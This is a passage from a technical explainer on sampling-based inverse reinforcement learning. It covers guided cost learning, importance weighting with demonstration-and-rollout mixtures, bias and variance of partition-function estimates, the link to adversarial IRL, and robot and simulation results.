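If the background comes only from A, the learner compares the demonstrations with themselves and $g$ cancels. The log-likelihood is then $-\log 10$ for every reward, so it gives the learner no information about how A compares with anything else.

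With background from C only, the estimate grows without limit as A's return rises, because nothing in the background counteracts the upward push on A, which stays at 1. At $g = 7$ the estimated log-likelihood is 0.11, which implies a probability of 1.12 for a single trajectory. An engineer would notice this impossible value here, but not on a real arm, where torques are continuous and a probability density can be above 1.

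Finn and colleagues encountered this failure in practice. They update the reward on small random batches, and they report that at this size the objective frequently became unbounded unless they added the demonstrations in each batch to the background. A few poor rollouts act like a background from C, but a large batch is more likely to contain some near-successes, and a smooth reward function can't easily separate their returns from those of the demonstrations. The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a one-sentence explanation, and a conference reviewer complained that the reason for adding the demonstrations was unclear.

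The reason is that a demonstration in the background puts a floor under the estimate of $Z$. If demonstration $i$ is also one of the $M$ background samples, the estimate $\hat Z$ is at least $\exp(R_\theta(\tau_i))/(M q(\tau_i))$. Therefore

$$R_\theta(\tau_i) - \log \hat Z \;\le\; \log\left(M q(\tau_i)\right),$$

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on the reward. Here $q$ has to be the distribution of the whole mixture, including the expert's unknown part. In the example, a background from A and C keeps the log-likelihood below $-\log 10$. The push on A also fades as A's return rises, from 0.40 at $g = 5$ to 0.004 at $g = 10$.

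Another way to stop unlimited growth is to cap the reward. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a clipped or sigmoid output, but for a different purpose. Bounding both the cost and $q$ allows the logarithm of the sum to be replaced by an upper bound that is a plain sum over samples, so the learner can update the reward after each new demonstration without waiting for a full batch. In the example, a cap would also stop A's return from growing without limit. But with background from C only, the learner would still push A up to the cap and C down to the floor, regardless of how much better A really was.

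### The region nobody visits

Adding demonstrations to the background doesn't help estimate group B's return. With background from A and C, the objective is bounded and correctly ranks A above C, but it doesn't contain $h$, so its gradient with respect to B's return is zero.

A neural network raises the returns of similar trajectories together, whereas a table with a separate entry for each trajectory would leave B's return at its initial value. The peg in group B ends up within millimetres of the hole, so a network that has learned to reward closeness to the hole may rate B as highly as A. If both returns are 5 above C's, the exact log-likelihood is $-3.28$, and lowering B's return to C's level would raise it to $-2.81$. The learner cannot detect this improvement because its estimate of the log-likelihood is $-2.81$ in both cases.

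This error is a bias caused by missing coverage, so a million more rollouts from the early policy would still leave the estimate of $\log Z$ too low by 0.47. The error also harms any policy trained on the reward. The maximum-entropy policy for $g = h = 5$ inserts the peg in 38% of attempts, rams it into the table in 38% and waves about in 25%.

However, such a policy also produces the data needed to correct the reward. Five rollouts from it include at least one trajectory from B about 91% of the time, compared with only 5% if the learner drew trajectories uniformly from the 1,000. Once B is in the background with correct weights, its return gets a push of $-0.38$. When B has fallen to the level of C, the same kind of policy rams the table in only 0.4% of attempts. So improving the policy between reward updates directs rollouts to where the reward is high, including where it is high without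 justification.

The policy may still miss some of these places. If it finds A first, it can settle there without ever trying B. Finn, Christiano and colleagues mention this risk for energy-based models, the wider class that includes maximum-entropy rewards. They note that a model may wrongly favor some region because the sampling procedure can't find it. The risk is particularly high for the controllers in guided cost learning, since each one varies around a single average motion. One controller can't divide its rollouts between two very different motions, so it has to find A and B in different rounds.

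### Guided cost learning step by step

The algorithm of Finn and colleagues repeats a short cycle:

1. Start with a controller that either moves at random or roughly tracks the average demonstration.
2. Run it on the robot, and add the new rollouts to those from all previous rounds.
3. Update the reward. Each gradient step uses a random batch of demonstrations and a random batch of stored rollouts, with the demonstrations added to the background.
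4. Improve the controller on the new reward, using the latest rollouts, and go back to step 2.

The engineer ends up with both a reward and a controller that performs the task. Keeping the old rollouts in step 2 saves robot time and preserves earlier corrections to the reward. If the controller rams the table in round 3 and never does so again, the rollouts from that round still keep the reward for ramming low.

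Many earlier methods solve the whole control problem for each candidate reward, then adjust the reward slightly. Solving it even once is difficult for a robot with unknown contact forces. Guided cost learning instead makes only one limited improvement to the controller per round.

The policy step adapts a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. For each of the 100 time steps, the learner fits a linear model that predicts the next state from the current state and torques. It then uses the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard technique from control engineering, to compute the best linear controller for those models. For the peg task, each model has 33 inputs (26 state variables and seven torques), but each round in the simulated tasks provides only five rollouts. The learner therefore also fits a cruder model to the data from all time steps and rounds, and uses it as a starting point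 for fitting each linear model.

The linear models are accurate only near the motions just recorded. To keep the new controller in that region, the algorithm limits its *KL divergence* (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the old one. Finn and colleagues also want the limit because early rewards are poor, and a controller free to change completely would overfit to them. The algorithm adapts the size of the limit by comparing predicted with actual improvement. Because the reward changes every round, the algorithm measures both under the previous round's reward.

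The controller maximizes its expected return plus the entropy of its trajectories. The optimum is $q(\tau) = \exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z$, which is also the ideal background, because every contribution $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/q(\tau)$ equals $Z$ and a single rollout would estimate it exactly. Without the entropy term, the controller would concentrate on one motion, as it did in a small point-mass test. The importance weights correct for the difference between the actual and ideal backgrounds, so the controller doesn't have to reach the optimum. Gleave and Toyer say that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update can be enough.

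The reward itself is a neural network with about 16,000 parameters for the peg task, and the data are 20 demonstrations and the rollouts. Finn and colleagues add two penalties to prevent overfitting. The first applies to demonstrations and rollouts, and it penalizes abrupt changes in how fast the cost $c_t$ rises or falls:

$$\sum_t \left[(c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1})\right]^2$$

The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and encourages the cost to keep falling as the expert approaches the goal. They describe it as favoring a strict decrease, but their printed formula penalizes only rises of more than one unit per step. The first penalty improved results in all four settings they tested, and without it the arm failed to insert the peg. The second helped in three of the four.

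Alternating between reward and policy updates does not obviously converge, but Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* that a related algorithm does. It recovers a reward under which the expert's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, using an expected number of samples of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Bringing the policy trained on that reward within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's policy takes order $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, so halving that error requires 16 times as many. The proof assumes a *generative model*, a simulator that can return a sampled next state for any state and action. A learner with such a simulator can sample from group B directly, but a robot has to get there by acting, so the guarantee doesn't cover problems caused by unvisited regions.

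### Methods with a fixed background

Sampling-based methods existed before guided cost learning, but the main ones chose their background samples only once. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) start from a baseline policy and look for the trajectory distribution closest to the baseline's that matches the expert's feature counts within a tolerance. The solution is the baseline's probability for each trajectory times $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))$, normalized. They estimate the gradient from one set of trajectories, which in their car-racing test came from choosing actions uniformly at random. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this kind of baseline uninformed and says the change guided cost learning made was to replace it with an improving policy.

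A fixed background worked well on the tasks in the 2011 paper by Boularias and colleagues. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, 10 demonstrations and a set of random trajectories gave a reward close to the expert's. On a 50-by-50 grid, 10 random trajectories were enough. In a simulated ball-in-a-cup game, where the player swings a ball on a string into a cup, the demonstrations were 10 recorded human movements. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded every time once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories.

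These tasks favored a fixed background in two ways. Every run on the grid began in a random cell, so even aimless movement visited most of it. The rewards were also weighted sums of features that the researchers had chosen. The racetrack reward had three features: crossing the finish line, leaving the track, and a constant. Once the data determine the weights, the weights determine the return of any trajectory in an unvisited region, including B. The ball-in-a-cup features included whether the ball was in the cup, which is close to a definition of success. A neural network that takes raw joint angles as input has no such restriction, so detecting its mistakes depends more heavily on the background.

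*Path integral* inverse reinforcement learning, the method in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013), draws its background samples near the demonstrations. It assumes only that each demonstration is better than similar movements, not that it is the best of all. The resulting problem is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck at a poor local solution. But the samples are only small variations on what the expert did. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, they would be insertions slightly worse than A, with nothing from C and probably nothing from B.

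Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) had already tried a partial remedy in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*. They started with 50 rollouts around a single demonstration and, in each round, added the trajectory that was best under the current cost. These additions gradually extended the background beyond the demonstration's neighborhood. Aghasadeghi and Bretl tested the method on a simulated point moving in a plane and called their results preliminary.

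More recently, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, used a simulated arm to compare the effects of different backgrounds. They note that trajectories outside the sample set can be more probable under the fitted model than the demonstration, and that this affects all methods of this kind. In each round, their method computes the optimal trajectory for the current cost and adds it to the background. The task was to steer a seven-joint arm around four boxes to a target. An early version of the cost sent the arm straight through the boxes. That trajectory, which rollouts near the demonstration could not have produced, gave the learner an example of what the cost failed to penalize.

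| Method on the simulated arm | Trajectories in the background | True cost of the resulting motion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed samples near the demonstration | 20 | 322.7 |
| The same, plus the current best each round | 55 | 8.9 |
| Current best each round | 14 | 8.6 |
| The demonstration itself | – | 7.6 |

With the fixed background, the arm mostly stood still. Mehrdad and colleagues attribute this to two conflicting features, one rewarding progress to the target and the other penalizing distance from a reference state. The learner never reduced the penalty enough. This explanation is compatible with poor coverage, since no trajectory near the demonstration shows an arm that hardly moves.

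But adding trajectories in every round wasn't enough by itself. In one of three simpler tests with a moving point, the method in the table's second row put so much weight on avoiding obstacles that a point behind them never reached its target. The comparison is also easier than most robot tasks, because a solver using the same features generated the demonstration, so those features could represent a correct cost. The new method also needs a model of the dynamics to compute its trajectories.

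### Results in simulation and on a robot

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy and path integral methods on three simulated tasks. One was steering a point around obstacles in a plane, which has simple physics but a complicated cost. The others were reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm and inserting a peg, which was the hardest of the three. They tested each method from four start conditions and averaged the results over four runs.

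A second ICML reviewer had asked whether policy learning was necessary, or whether an earlier method with a neural network cost would do as well. The comparison helps answer this because Finn and colleagues extended both earlier methods to use neural network costs. Guided cost learning could generally learn more complex tasks than those methods could. Giving the earlier methods more background samples generally didn't improve them, which Finn and colleagues attribute to all the samples coming from the same distribution. If anything, the sample counts favor the earlier methods, because they leave out the further rollouts those methods needed to train a policy on the finished cost.

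They then tested two tasks on a PR2, a research robot with two arms, with relative entropy as the only baseline because it had done better in simulation. In the first task, the robot had to place a plate in a particular slot of a dish rack. People guided the arm through 20 demonstrations at nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the robot learned at a tenth position between them. An attempt succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

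The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. The target cup's position varied within a 28 cm by 13 cm rectangle across the 30 demonstrations, and the robot had to locate the cup from camera images. The "success rates" for this task are the percentage of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, not the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Task and form of the cost | Relative entropy baseline | Guided cost learning, jointly trained policy | Guided cost learning, new policy on the learned cost |
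|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% (100 rollouts) | 100% (90) | 100% (90) |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% (150 and 150) | 84.7% (75 and 130) | 34% (75 and 130) |
| Pouring, affine | 0% (150) | 0% (120) | Not reported |

The pouring results with a neural network are averages over two positions of the target cup, so they have two rollout counts. All the counts cover learning the cost and exclude any rollouts for training a new policy afterward. The affine cost, a simpler formula without the network's hidden layer, failed under both methods, so on this task an adaptive background couldn't compensate for a reward function that was too limited.

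In the last column, the engineer keeps only the learned cost and uses it to train new policies for other target positions. This is the fairer comparison with the baseline, which also trains its policy after the cost is finished. On the dish task, the difference is 100 percentage points. On pouring, the new policies score 34% against the baseline's 10%, or about five almonds against one and a half. The jointly trained policy delivered nearly 13 of the 15 almonds, so most of its advantage on pouring came from learning the policy and the cost together for that cup position. The learned costs for the harder tasks explained the demonstrations only locally. Finn and colleagues don't report how many test runs the percentages are based on, which makes the pouring figures especially hard to judge.

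In the robot experiments, every method started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations and used a neural network cost. The main remaining difference was whether the background samples changed with the policy, so the dish result is good evidence that this mattered there, but weaker evidence that adaptive sampling alone would be enough elsewhere. Gleave and Toyer regard several other parts of the method as necessary in practice, including demonstrations among the background samples and a cost network and penalties well suited to reaching a goal. They also report that a later version, which trains a classifier to distinguish whole demonstrations from whole rollouts, performs poorly. Its successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, compares individual state-action pairs instead.

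## Choosing the mixture and its weights

Adding demonstrations to the background samples keeps the objective bounded, but the learner must then estimate the expert's trajectory probabilities to compute the importance weights.

### Half demonstrations, half rollouts

Finn, Christiano and colleagues draw half of the background samples from the demonstrations and half from the policy. Let $p_E(\tau)$ be the probability that the expert produces trajectory $\tau$, and $q(\tau)$ the probability that the policy does. The mixture distribution is $\mu(\tau) = \tfrac12 p_E(\tau) + \tfrac12 q(\tau)$, and the estimate of the partition function from $M$ samples is

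$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))}{\tfrac12 \tilde p(\tau_j) + \tfrac12 q(\tau_j)},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the learner's estimate of $p_E$.

The denominator for a given trajectory is the same whether the expert or the policy produced it. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the policy inserts the peg 10% of the time, jams it 40% and hovers 50%. If the expert always inserts it, the mixture contains 55% insertions, 20% jams and 25% hovering. An insertion now contributes $e^2/0.55 = 13.4$ to the average, compared with 73.9 when all the samples were rollouts. A jam contributes 5 and a hovering rollout 4. The average is still 9.39, the true value of $Z$, but it no longer depends on a rare outcome with a large weight.

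For $\tilde p$, the learner can fit a simple density model to the demonstrations, or it can use the current reward model, $\tilde p(\tau) = \exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z$. With the reward model, the denominator is never smaller than half of $\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z$, so

$$\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{\tfrac12 \exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z + \tfrac12 q(\tau)} \;\le\; 2Z.$$

With this choice of density, no single sample can contribute more than $2Z$, however rarely the policy produces it. Including a demonstration in the background already gave $\hat Z$ a lower bound. The upper bound on each term uses the learner's value of $Z$ in $\tilde p$, so an error in that value also changes the bound.

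However, the current model approximates the expert poorly until the reward fits. In the example, it gives insertion a probability of 79%, while the expert inserts every time. With the model's probabilities in the denominator, an insertion contributes 16.7, which is below the ceiling of 18.8, but the average is 10.8 instead of 9.39. Finn, Christiano and colleagues call the mixture estimate unbiased. This holds if $\tilde p$ equals $p_E$, a condition the current model approaches only as the fit succeeds.

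### The same idea in statistics

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed this kind of safeguard for simulations in general. Suppose a statistician wants averages under a target distribution $f$ but samples mostly from some other distribution $g_0$. Hesterberg's *defensive mixture* draws a share $\lambda$ of the samples from $f$ itself:

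$$g(x) = \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda)\, g_0(x), \qquad \frac{f(x)}{g(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = \tfrac12$ the weight is at most 2. The reward learner's bound has an extra factor of $Z$ because $\exp(R_\theta)$ is $Z$ times the target probability. Hesterberg generally used $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values for difficult problems where $g_0$ is a poor guide to the important regions. He found that the exact value matters little as long as it isn't close to zero.

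Hesterberg could sample from his target distribution and compute its density, as in his case study, where he simulated the oil inventory of a large utility. A reward learner can't sample from $p_\theta$ directly, because that would require the best policy for the current reward, so it uses demonstrations from $p_E$ instead. The weights are still bounded, but Hesterberg's guarantee of an unbiased estimate no longer holds.

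A more general version, called multiple importance sampling, handles any number of sampling distributions. Its standard rule, the *balance heuristic*, divides each sample's value by the average density of all the sources, weighted by how many samples each one supplied. *Optimality in importance sampling*, a 2025 survey of such methods, describes the rule as nearly optimal in variance. But the chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling*, which develops the method, presents the method as a way to combine samplers that are each potentially good, not to make a good sampler out of several bad ones. In the example with 1,000 trajectories, neither the expert nor the policy ever rams the table, so no choice of weights can reveal what reward ramming should get.

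### Variance, coverage and bias in numbers

Suppose successful insertions account for 90% of $Z$, and the policy succeeds in 1% of its rollouts. A batch of $M = 50$ rollouts then has a 61% chance ($0.99^{50}$) of containing no success. Such a batch contains only trajectories from the other 10% of $Z$, so its estimate of $\log Z$ is too low by 2.29.

In the 31% of batches with exactly one success, the estimate is 1.9 times $Z$, because that success contributes $0.9/0.01 = 90$ times $Z$. Over all possible batches, the estimate still averages exactly $Z$, because the policy has some probability of reaching every region.

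They don't cancel in the logarithm. The size of the remaining bias depends on how badly the background matches the model's distribution, which the *chi-squared divergence* measures:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_\tau \frac{p_\theta(\tau)^2}{\mu(\tau)} - 1.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the background contains only rollouts, $q$ replaces $\mu$. If the learner uses correct weights, the relative error $x = \hat Z/Z - 1$ has mean zero and variance $\chi^2/M$. For small errors, $\log(1+x) \approx x - x^2/2$, so $\log \hat Z$ is on average about $\chi^2/(2M)$ below $\log Z$.

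In the example, $\chi^2 = 0.9^2/0.01 + 0.1^2/0.99 - 1$, which is about 80, and the formula gives a bias of 0.80. The exact bias is 1.07, because the approximation is less accurate when errors are this large. The gradient of the reward has a similar bias because it divides each weight by the sum of the weights. Hesterberg shows that the bias of such ratios shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples.

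If half the samples are demonstrations, and 90% of those are successes, the share of successes in the background rises from 1% to 45.5%, and a batch of 50 is practically certain to contain a success. Each success contributes 1.98 times $Z$ instead of 90 times, and $\chi^2$ falls from 80 to 0.8. The bias of the logarithm is then only 0.008.

These figures assume that the learner knows the expert's density. If $\tilde p$ is twice the true density for successes, their denominator is 0.905 instead of 0.455. The successes then contribute 45% of the true $Z$ instead of 90%, and the estimate of $\log Z$ is 0.59 too low. More samples don't help, because the average converges to the wrong value. $\tilde p$ can be this far off over such a large region only because it doesn't have to sum to one. If the learner uses its current model with a $Z$ that is half the true value, $\tilde p$ is doubled everywhere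 and the error is about 0.61.

The next table shows results for different shares of demonstrations. All columns except the last assume the correct density. The scatter is the standard deviation of $\hat Z$ with 50 samples, as a percentage of $Z$.

| Demonstrations in the background | Successes in the background | Contribution of each success | $\chi^2$ | Scatter of $\hat Z$ | Error in $\log Z$ if $\tilde p$ is doubled for successes |
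|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90 $Z$ | 80 | 126% | 0 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9.1 $Z$ | 7.2 | 38% | −0.56 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 1.98 $Z$ | 0.8 | 13% | −0.59 |
| 90% | 81.1% | 1.11 $Z$ | 0.05 | 3% | −0.60 |

Demonstrations sharply reduce the variance and supply the missing coverage, but they introduce a bias. Cutting their share from 90% to 10% barely reduces that bias, because they still account for most of the density among successes.

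The last row looks better than it would be in practice because its calculation treats every demonstration as a fresh draw from exactly the right distribution. The peg task had 20 demonstrations, so a batch with 45 would repeat many of them, and a repeat adds no information. The batch would also contain only five rollouts, and the learner depends on rollouts to learn about behavior that the expert avoids.

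### How a wrong density changes the reward

The error in $\log Z$ affects the fit because it varies with the reward: the doubled density reduces the weight of successes only. The fit stops when successes make up 90% of the weighted background, as they do in the demonstrations. Since successes get about half their correct weight, this happens only when the model's odds of success reach 17.9 to 1 instead of the correct 9 to 1. The return of a success is then too high by 0.69. A density that is too low causes the opposite error.

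The error shrinks as the policy improves. Once the policy also succeeds 90% of the time, the error in the return falls to 0.41, because the policy's own density, which is known exactly, makes up more of the denominator. By then the learner could leave the demonstrations out of the background and remove this error completely. The demonstrations are needed most in the early rounds, when the policy almost never succeeds.

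The estimated density of a whole trajectory can easily be wrong by a factor of two, because an error of 0.7% per step in the same direction compounds to that over 100 steps. For guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian distribution over trajectories to the demonstrations. A peg trajectory contains 3,300 numbers, 33 for each of 100 steps. Twenty demonstrations can't determine how all of these vary together, so the fit needs a simplified covariance structure. A single Gaussian can also have the wrong shape. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, its peak is in the middle, at the obstacle.

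In *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann (2026) analyze a different procedure, which avoids the bias by fitting a density to existing samples and then drawing new samples from it. The weights are exact because the density that produced the new samples is known. A bad fit increases the variance, possibly without limit, but it doesn't bias the plain weighted average. They also consider adding a fixed, widely spread distribution to the mixture so that no region has too little density.

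A robot can generate trajectories by running a cloned controller, whose action probabilities are known. It can't draw them from an arbitrary density, because they have to obey physics. Guided cost learning runs a cloned controller in its first round if the engineer starts it from one fitted to the demonstrations. These rollouts have exact weights, but they take robot time and cover the successful region only if the clone succeeds reasonably often.

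### The point-mass test

Finn and colleagues tested how much the estimated density matters on a problem with a known answer. They generated 40 demonstrations of a simulated point moving to the origin from four starting positions, using four Gaussian trajectory distributions they had specified. They ran guided cost learning and measured the KL divergence between its trajectories and the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps.

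| Importance weights | Result |
|---|---|
| True density for the demonstrations | KL divergence 230.66 |
| Estimated density for the demonstrations | KL divergence 272.71 |
| No weights for demonstrations or rollouts | Similar mean, but variance far too large |

Estimating the density made the divergence 18% larger, which Finn and colleagues consider a small increase. Dropping the weights increased it more. Kalakrishnan and colleagues, and Aghasadeghi and Bretl, had suggested leaving the weights out, but this result is evidence against doing so when the aim is to recover the whole distribution. Leaving them out might matter less for a robot that only needs one good average motion.

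The test was also easy for the density estimate, because the demonstrations were Gaussian, the task was simple enough for the method to learn the exact cost, and there were twice as many demonstrations as for the peg task. The test doesn't show how well a Gaussian fit works for 20 human demonstrations of placing a plate in a rack.

### The reward learner as a classifier

A learner can also get the weights by training a classifier to tell demonstrations from rollouts. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) works in a similar way. It consists of a generator, which produces samples such as images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that a sample is real. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. With equal numbers of both kinds, the best possible discriminator is

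$$D^*(\tau) = \frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_E(\tau) + q(\tau)}.$$

Most GANs can't compute $q$, but a robot's policy provides it. Finn, Christiano and colleagues therefore insert the known $q$ and replace $p_E$ with the maximum-entropy model:

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z}{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z + q(\tau)}.$$

The log-odds that $\tau$ is a demonstration are then $R_\theta(\tau) - \log q(\tau) - \log Z$, so this is ordinary logistic regression with $R_\theta(\tau) - \log q(\tau)$ as the input and $-\log Z$ as an adjustable constant.

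The discriminator minimizes the usual classification loss, $-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\log D_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D_\theta)]$. Let $\tilde\mu(\tau) = \tfrac12\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z + \tfrac12 q(\tau)$, which is the mixture density with the current model in place of the expert. Both probabilities have $2\tilde\mu$ as their denominator, so the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{p_E}[R_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\log\tilde\mu].$$

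Setting the derivative with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{\tilde\mu(\tau)}\right],$$

which is the mixture estimate from the start of this section. The derivative with respect to the reward's parameters is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[\nabla_\theta R_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z}{\tilde\mu(\tau)}\,\nabla_\theta R_\theta\right].$$

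A step against this gradient raises the returns of the demonstrations and lowers those of the weighted background, exactly as in guided cost learning. The generator's objective also matches the policy objective there. Finn, Christiano and colleagues train the generator to maximize $\log D_\theta - \log(1-D_\theta)$, which equals $R_\theta - \log q - \log Z$. Averaged over rollouts, this is the expected return plus the entropy of the policy, minus a constant.

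The match holds only if $Z$ is at its optimal value when the reward changes and the learner treats the importance weights as constants when it differentiates $\log \hat Z$. The classifier also uses the current model as its density estimate, so it has the same bias in $Z$ until the reward fits.

Inserting $q$ makes the best reward independent of the policy, because the discriminator is optimal when $\exp(R_\theta)/Z = p_E$, whether the rollouts are good or bad. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, uses an unrestricted discriminator. Once the GAIL policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, which leaves no reward to extract.

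### From whole trajectories to single steps

Finn, Christiano and colleagues didn't test their classifier, but Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) did in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that it learned very poorly. They attribute this to the high variance of estimates that use whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability under the policy is a product of 100 or more action probabilities, so moderate mismatches at each step multiply. If each step has a $\chi^2$ of 0.05 and the steps are independent, 100 steps together have a $\chi^2$ of $1.05^{100} - 1$, or about 130. Shkurti warns in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)* that a single weight may dominate the estimate when the samples have many dimensions.

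Classifying whole trajectories also leaves few positive examples. Twenty peg demonstrations give a trajectory classifier 20 positive examples and a single-step classifier 2,000, although neighboring steps are very similar. Fu and colleagues found that the trajectory classifier easily overfits and then gives the policy a poor learning signal. If it can recognize every demonstration by some irrelevant detail, it can separate demonstrations from rollouts without learning which rollouts came closer to succeeding.

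Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) classifies individual state-action pairs. It calculates the probability $D_\theta(s,a)$ that a pair came from a demonstration. The corresponding log-odds are $f_\theta(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$, where $f_\theta$ is a learned function.

The justification starts from the fact that a return is a sum over steps. The gradient of the maximum-causal-entropy likelihood is therefore also a sum:

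$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)] \Big).$$

Computing it requires the frequency with which the model visits each state-action pair at each step, but not the probability of any complete trajectory. Fu and colleagues again estimate the second term with an equal mixture of the policy and a rough model of the expert, because the policy covers the demonstrations poorly early in training.

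Differentiating the classifier's loss produces a gradient of the same form, with $f_\theta$ as the reward and a weight of

$$\frac{\exp(f_\theta(s,a))}{\tfrac12\exp(f_\theta(s,a)) + \tfrac12\pi(a \mid s)}$$

on each background pair. This weight never exceeds 2, and no product over 100 steps appears in it. But it corrects only for the choice of action. A full correction would also need the probability of reaching state $s$ at step $t$, which the learner doesn't know. In the derivation, Fu and colleagues multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the policy's own state frequencies. The result matches the likelihood gradient only when the policy is already optimal for the current reward. AIRL thus accepts some bias during training in exchange for a large reduction in variance.

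The change also affects what the learner recovers. When the policy matches the expert, $D_\theta$ is one half everywhere, so $f_\theta(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a \mid s)$. This is the expert's *advantage*, which measures how good an action is compared with the alternatives in the same state. The advantage is enough to imitate the expert in the original environment, but Fu and colleagues had to add structure to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes.

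The comparison used four simulated control tasks, and each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. The table shows average returns under that reward over five runs, so higher numbers are better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory classifier | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
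| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

On Ant, a four-legged walking figure, a random policy scores −108.1. AIRL closes about 82% of the gap between that score and the expert's, and the trajectory classifier closes 35%. On Swimmer, the trajectory classifier is barely better than the random policy, which scores −11.5.

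GAIL does about as well as AIRL even though its classifier doesn't include the policy's density. This suggests that most of the improvement on these tasks comes from using single steps rather than from treating the weights more accurately. The methods also used different network designs, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate that change. It isn't evidence against guided cost learning as a whole either. The original algorithm worked on a real robot with whole trajectories, but it used local linear controllers, two penalties on the reward and an explicit estimate of the demonstrations' density.

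### Demonstrations and rollouts from the same starts

A classifier can also separate demonstrations from rollouts by features unrelated to behavior. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) reports this problem in video games that generate a new level for each attempt. Suppose there are three demonstrations, from levels with three objects and four enemies, five objects and one enemy, and seven objects and two enemies. The classifier can then reject a rollout from a level with one object and four enemies by counting the objects and enemies, whatever the policy does.

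To solve this, they fixed a small set of levels and collected both the demonstrations and the rollouts there. In a maze game with two or three connected rooms, a reward learned from 40 levels with one demonstration each trained a near-expert policy for the full range of levels. When they instead collected rollouts from the full range, still with 40 demonstrations, the classifier's loss quickly fell to zero and the policy trained on the reward performed poorly.

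The maximum-entropy model implies the same precaution. Different starting states allow different trajectories, so each has its own partition function, and a demonstration from one level gives little information about the $Z$ of another. For the peg, the background for a demonstration should come from the same hole position where possible. Camera images create a similar problem. Finn and colleagues note that when a person demonstrates by guiding the arm by hand, the images differ greatly from those of rollouts. A classifier given these images could learn to detect the person.

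### Reusing old rollouts

Because guided cost learning keeps its old rollouts, the background after $k$ rounds contains samples from $k$ different controllers $q_1, \dots, q_k$. Finn and colleagues weight each sample by the inverse of the average density under all of them:

$$z_j = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\kappa=1}^{k} q_\kappa(\tau_j)\right]^{-1}.$$

They call this average the *fusion distribution*. It is the denominator in the balance heuristic when each distribution has the same number of samples. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) uses the same denominator for methods that adapt many sampling distributions at once.

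The simpler alternative is to divide each sample by its density under the controller that produced it. Suppose an early controller succeeds 1% of the time and a later one 50%, and successes again account for 90% of $Z$. With separate weights, a success from the early controller contributes 90 times $Z$ and one from the later controller 1.8 times $Z$, even if the trajectories are identical. With fusion weights, both contribute $0.9/0.255 = 3.5$ times $Z$. If half the samples come from each controller, fusion weights reduce the variance of $\hat Z/Z$ from $40.3/M$ to $1.5/M$. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that fusion weights require more density calculations, since the learner has to evaluate each sample under every source. For 100 rollouts and 20 controllers, that means 2,000 evaluations, which take negligible time compared with a rollout on a robot.

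Bad early controllers do limited harm. According to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014), the variance with $J$ sources is at most $J$ times the variance from the best single source with the same total number of samples. Using twenty rounds of five rollouts each therefore never gives higher variance than using only the five rollouts from the best round. But if one controller is much better than the rest, drawing all the samples from it would be more efficient.

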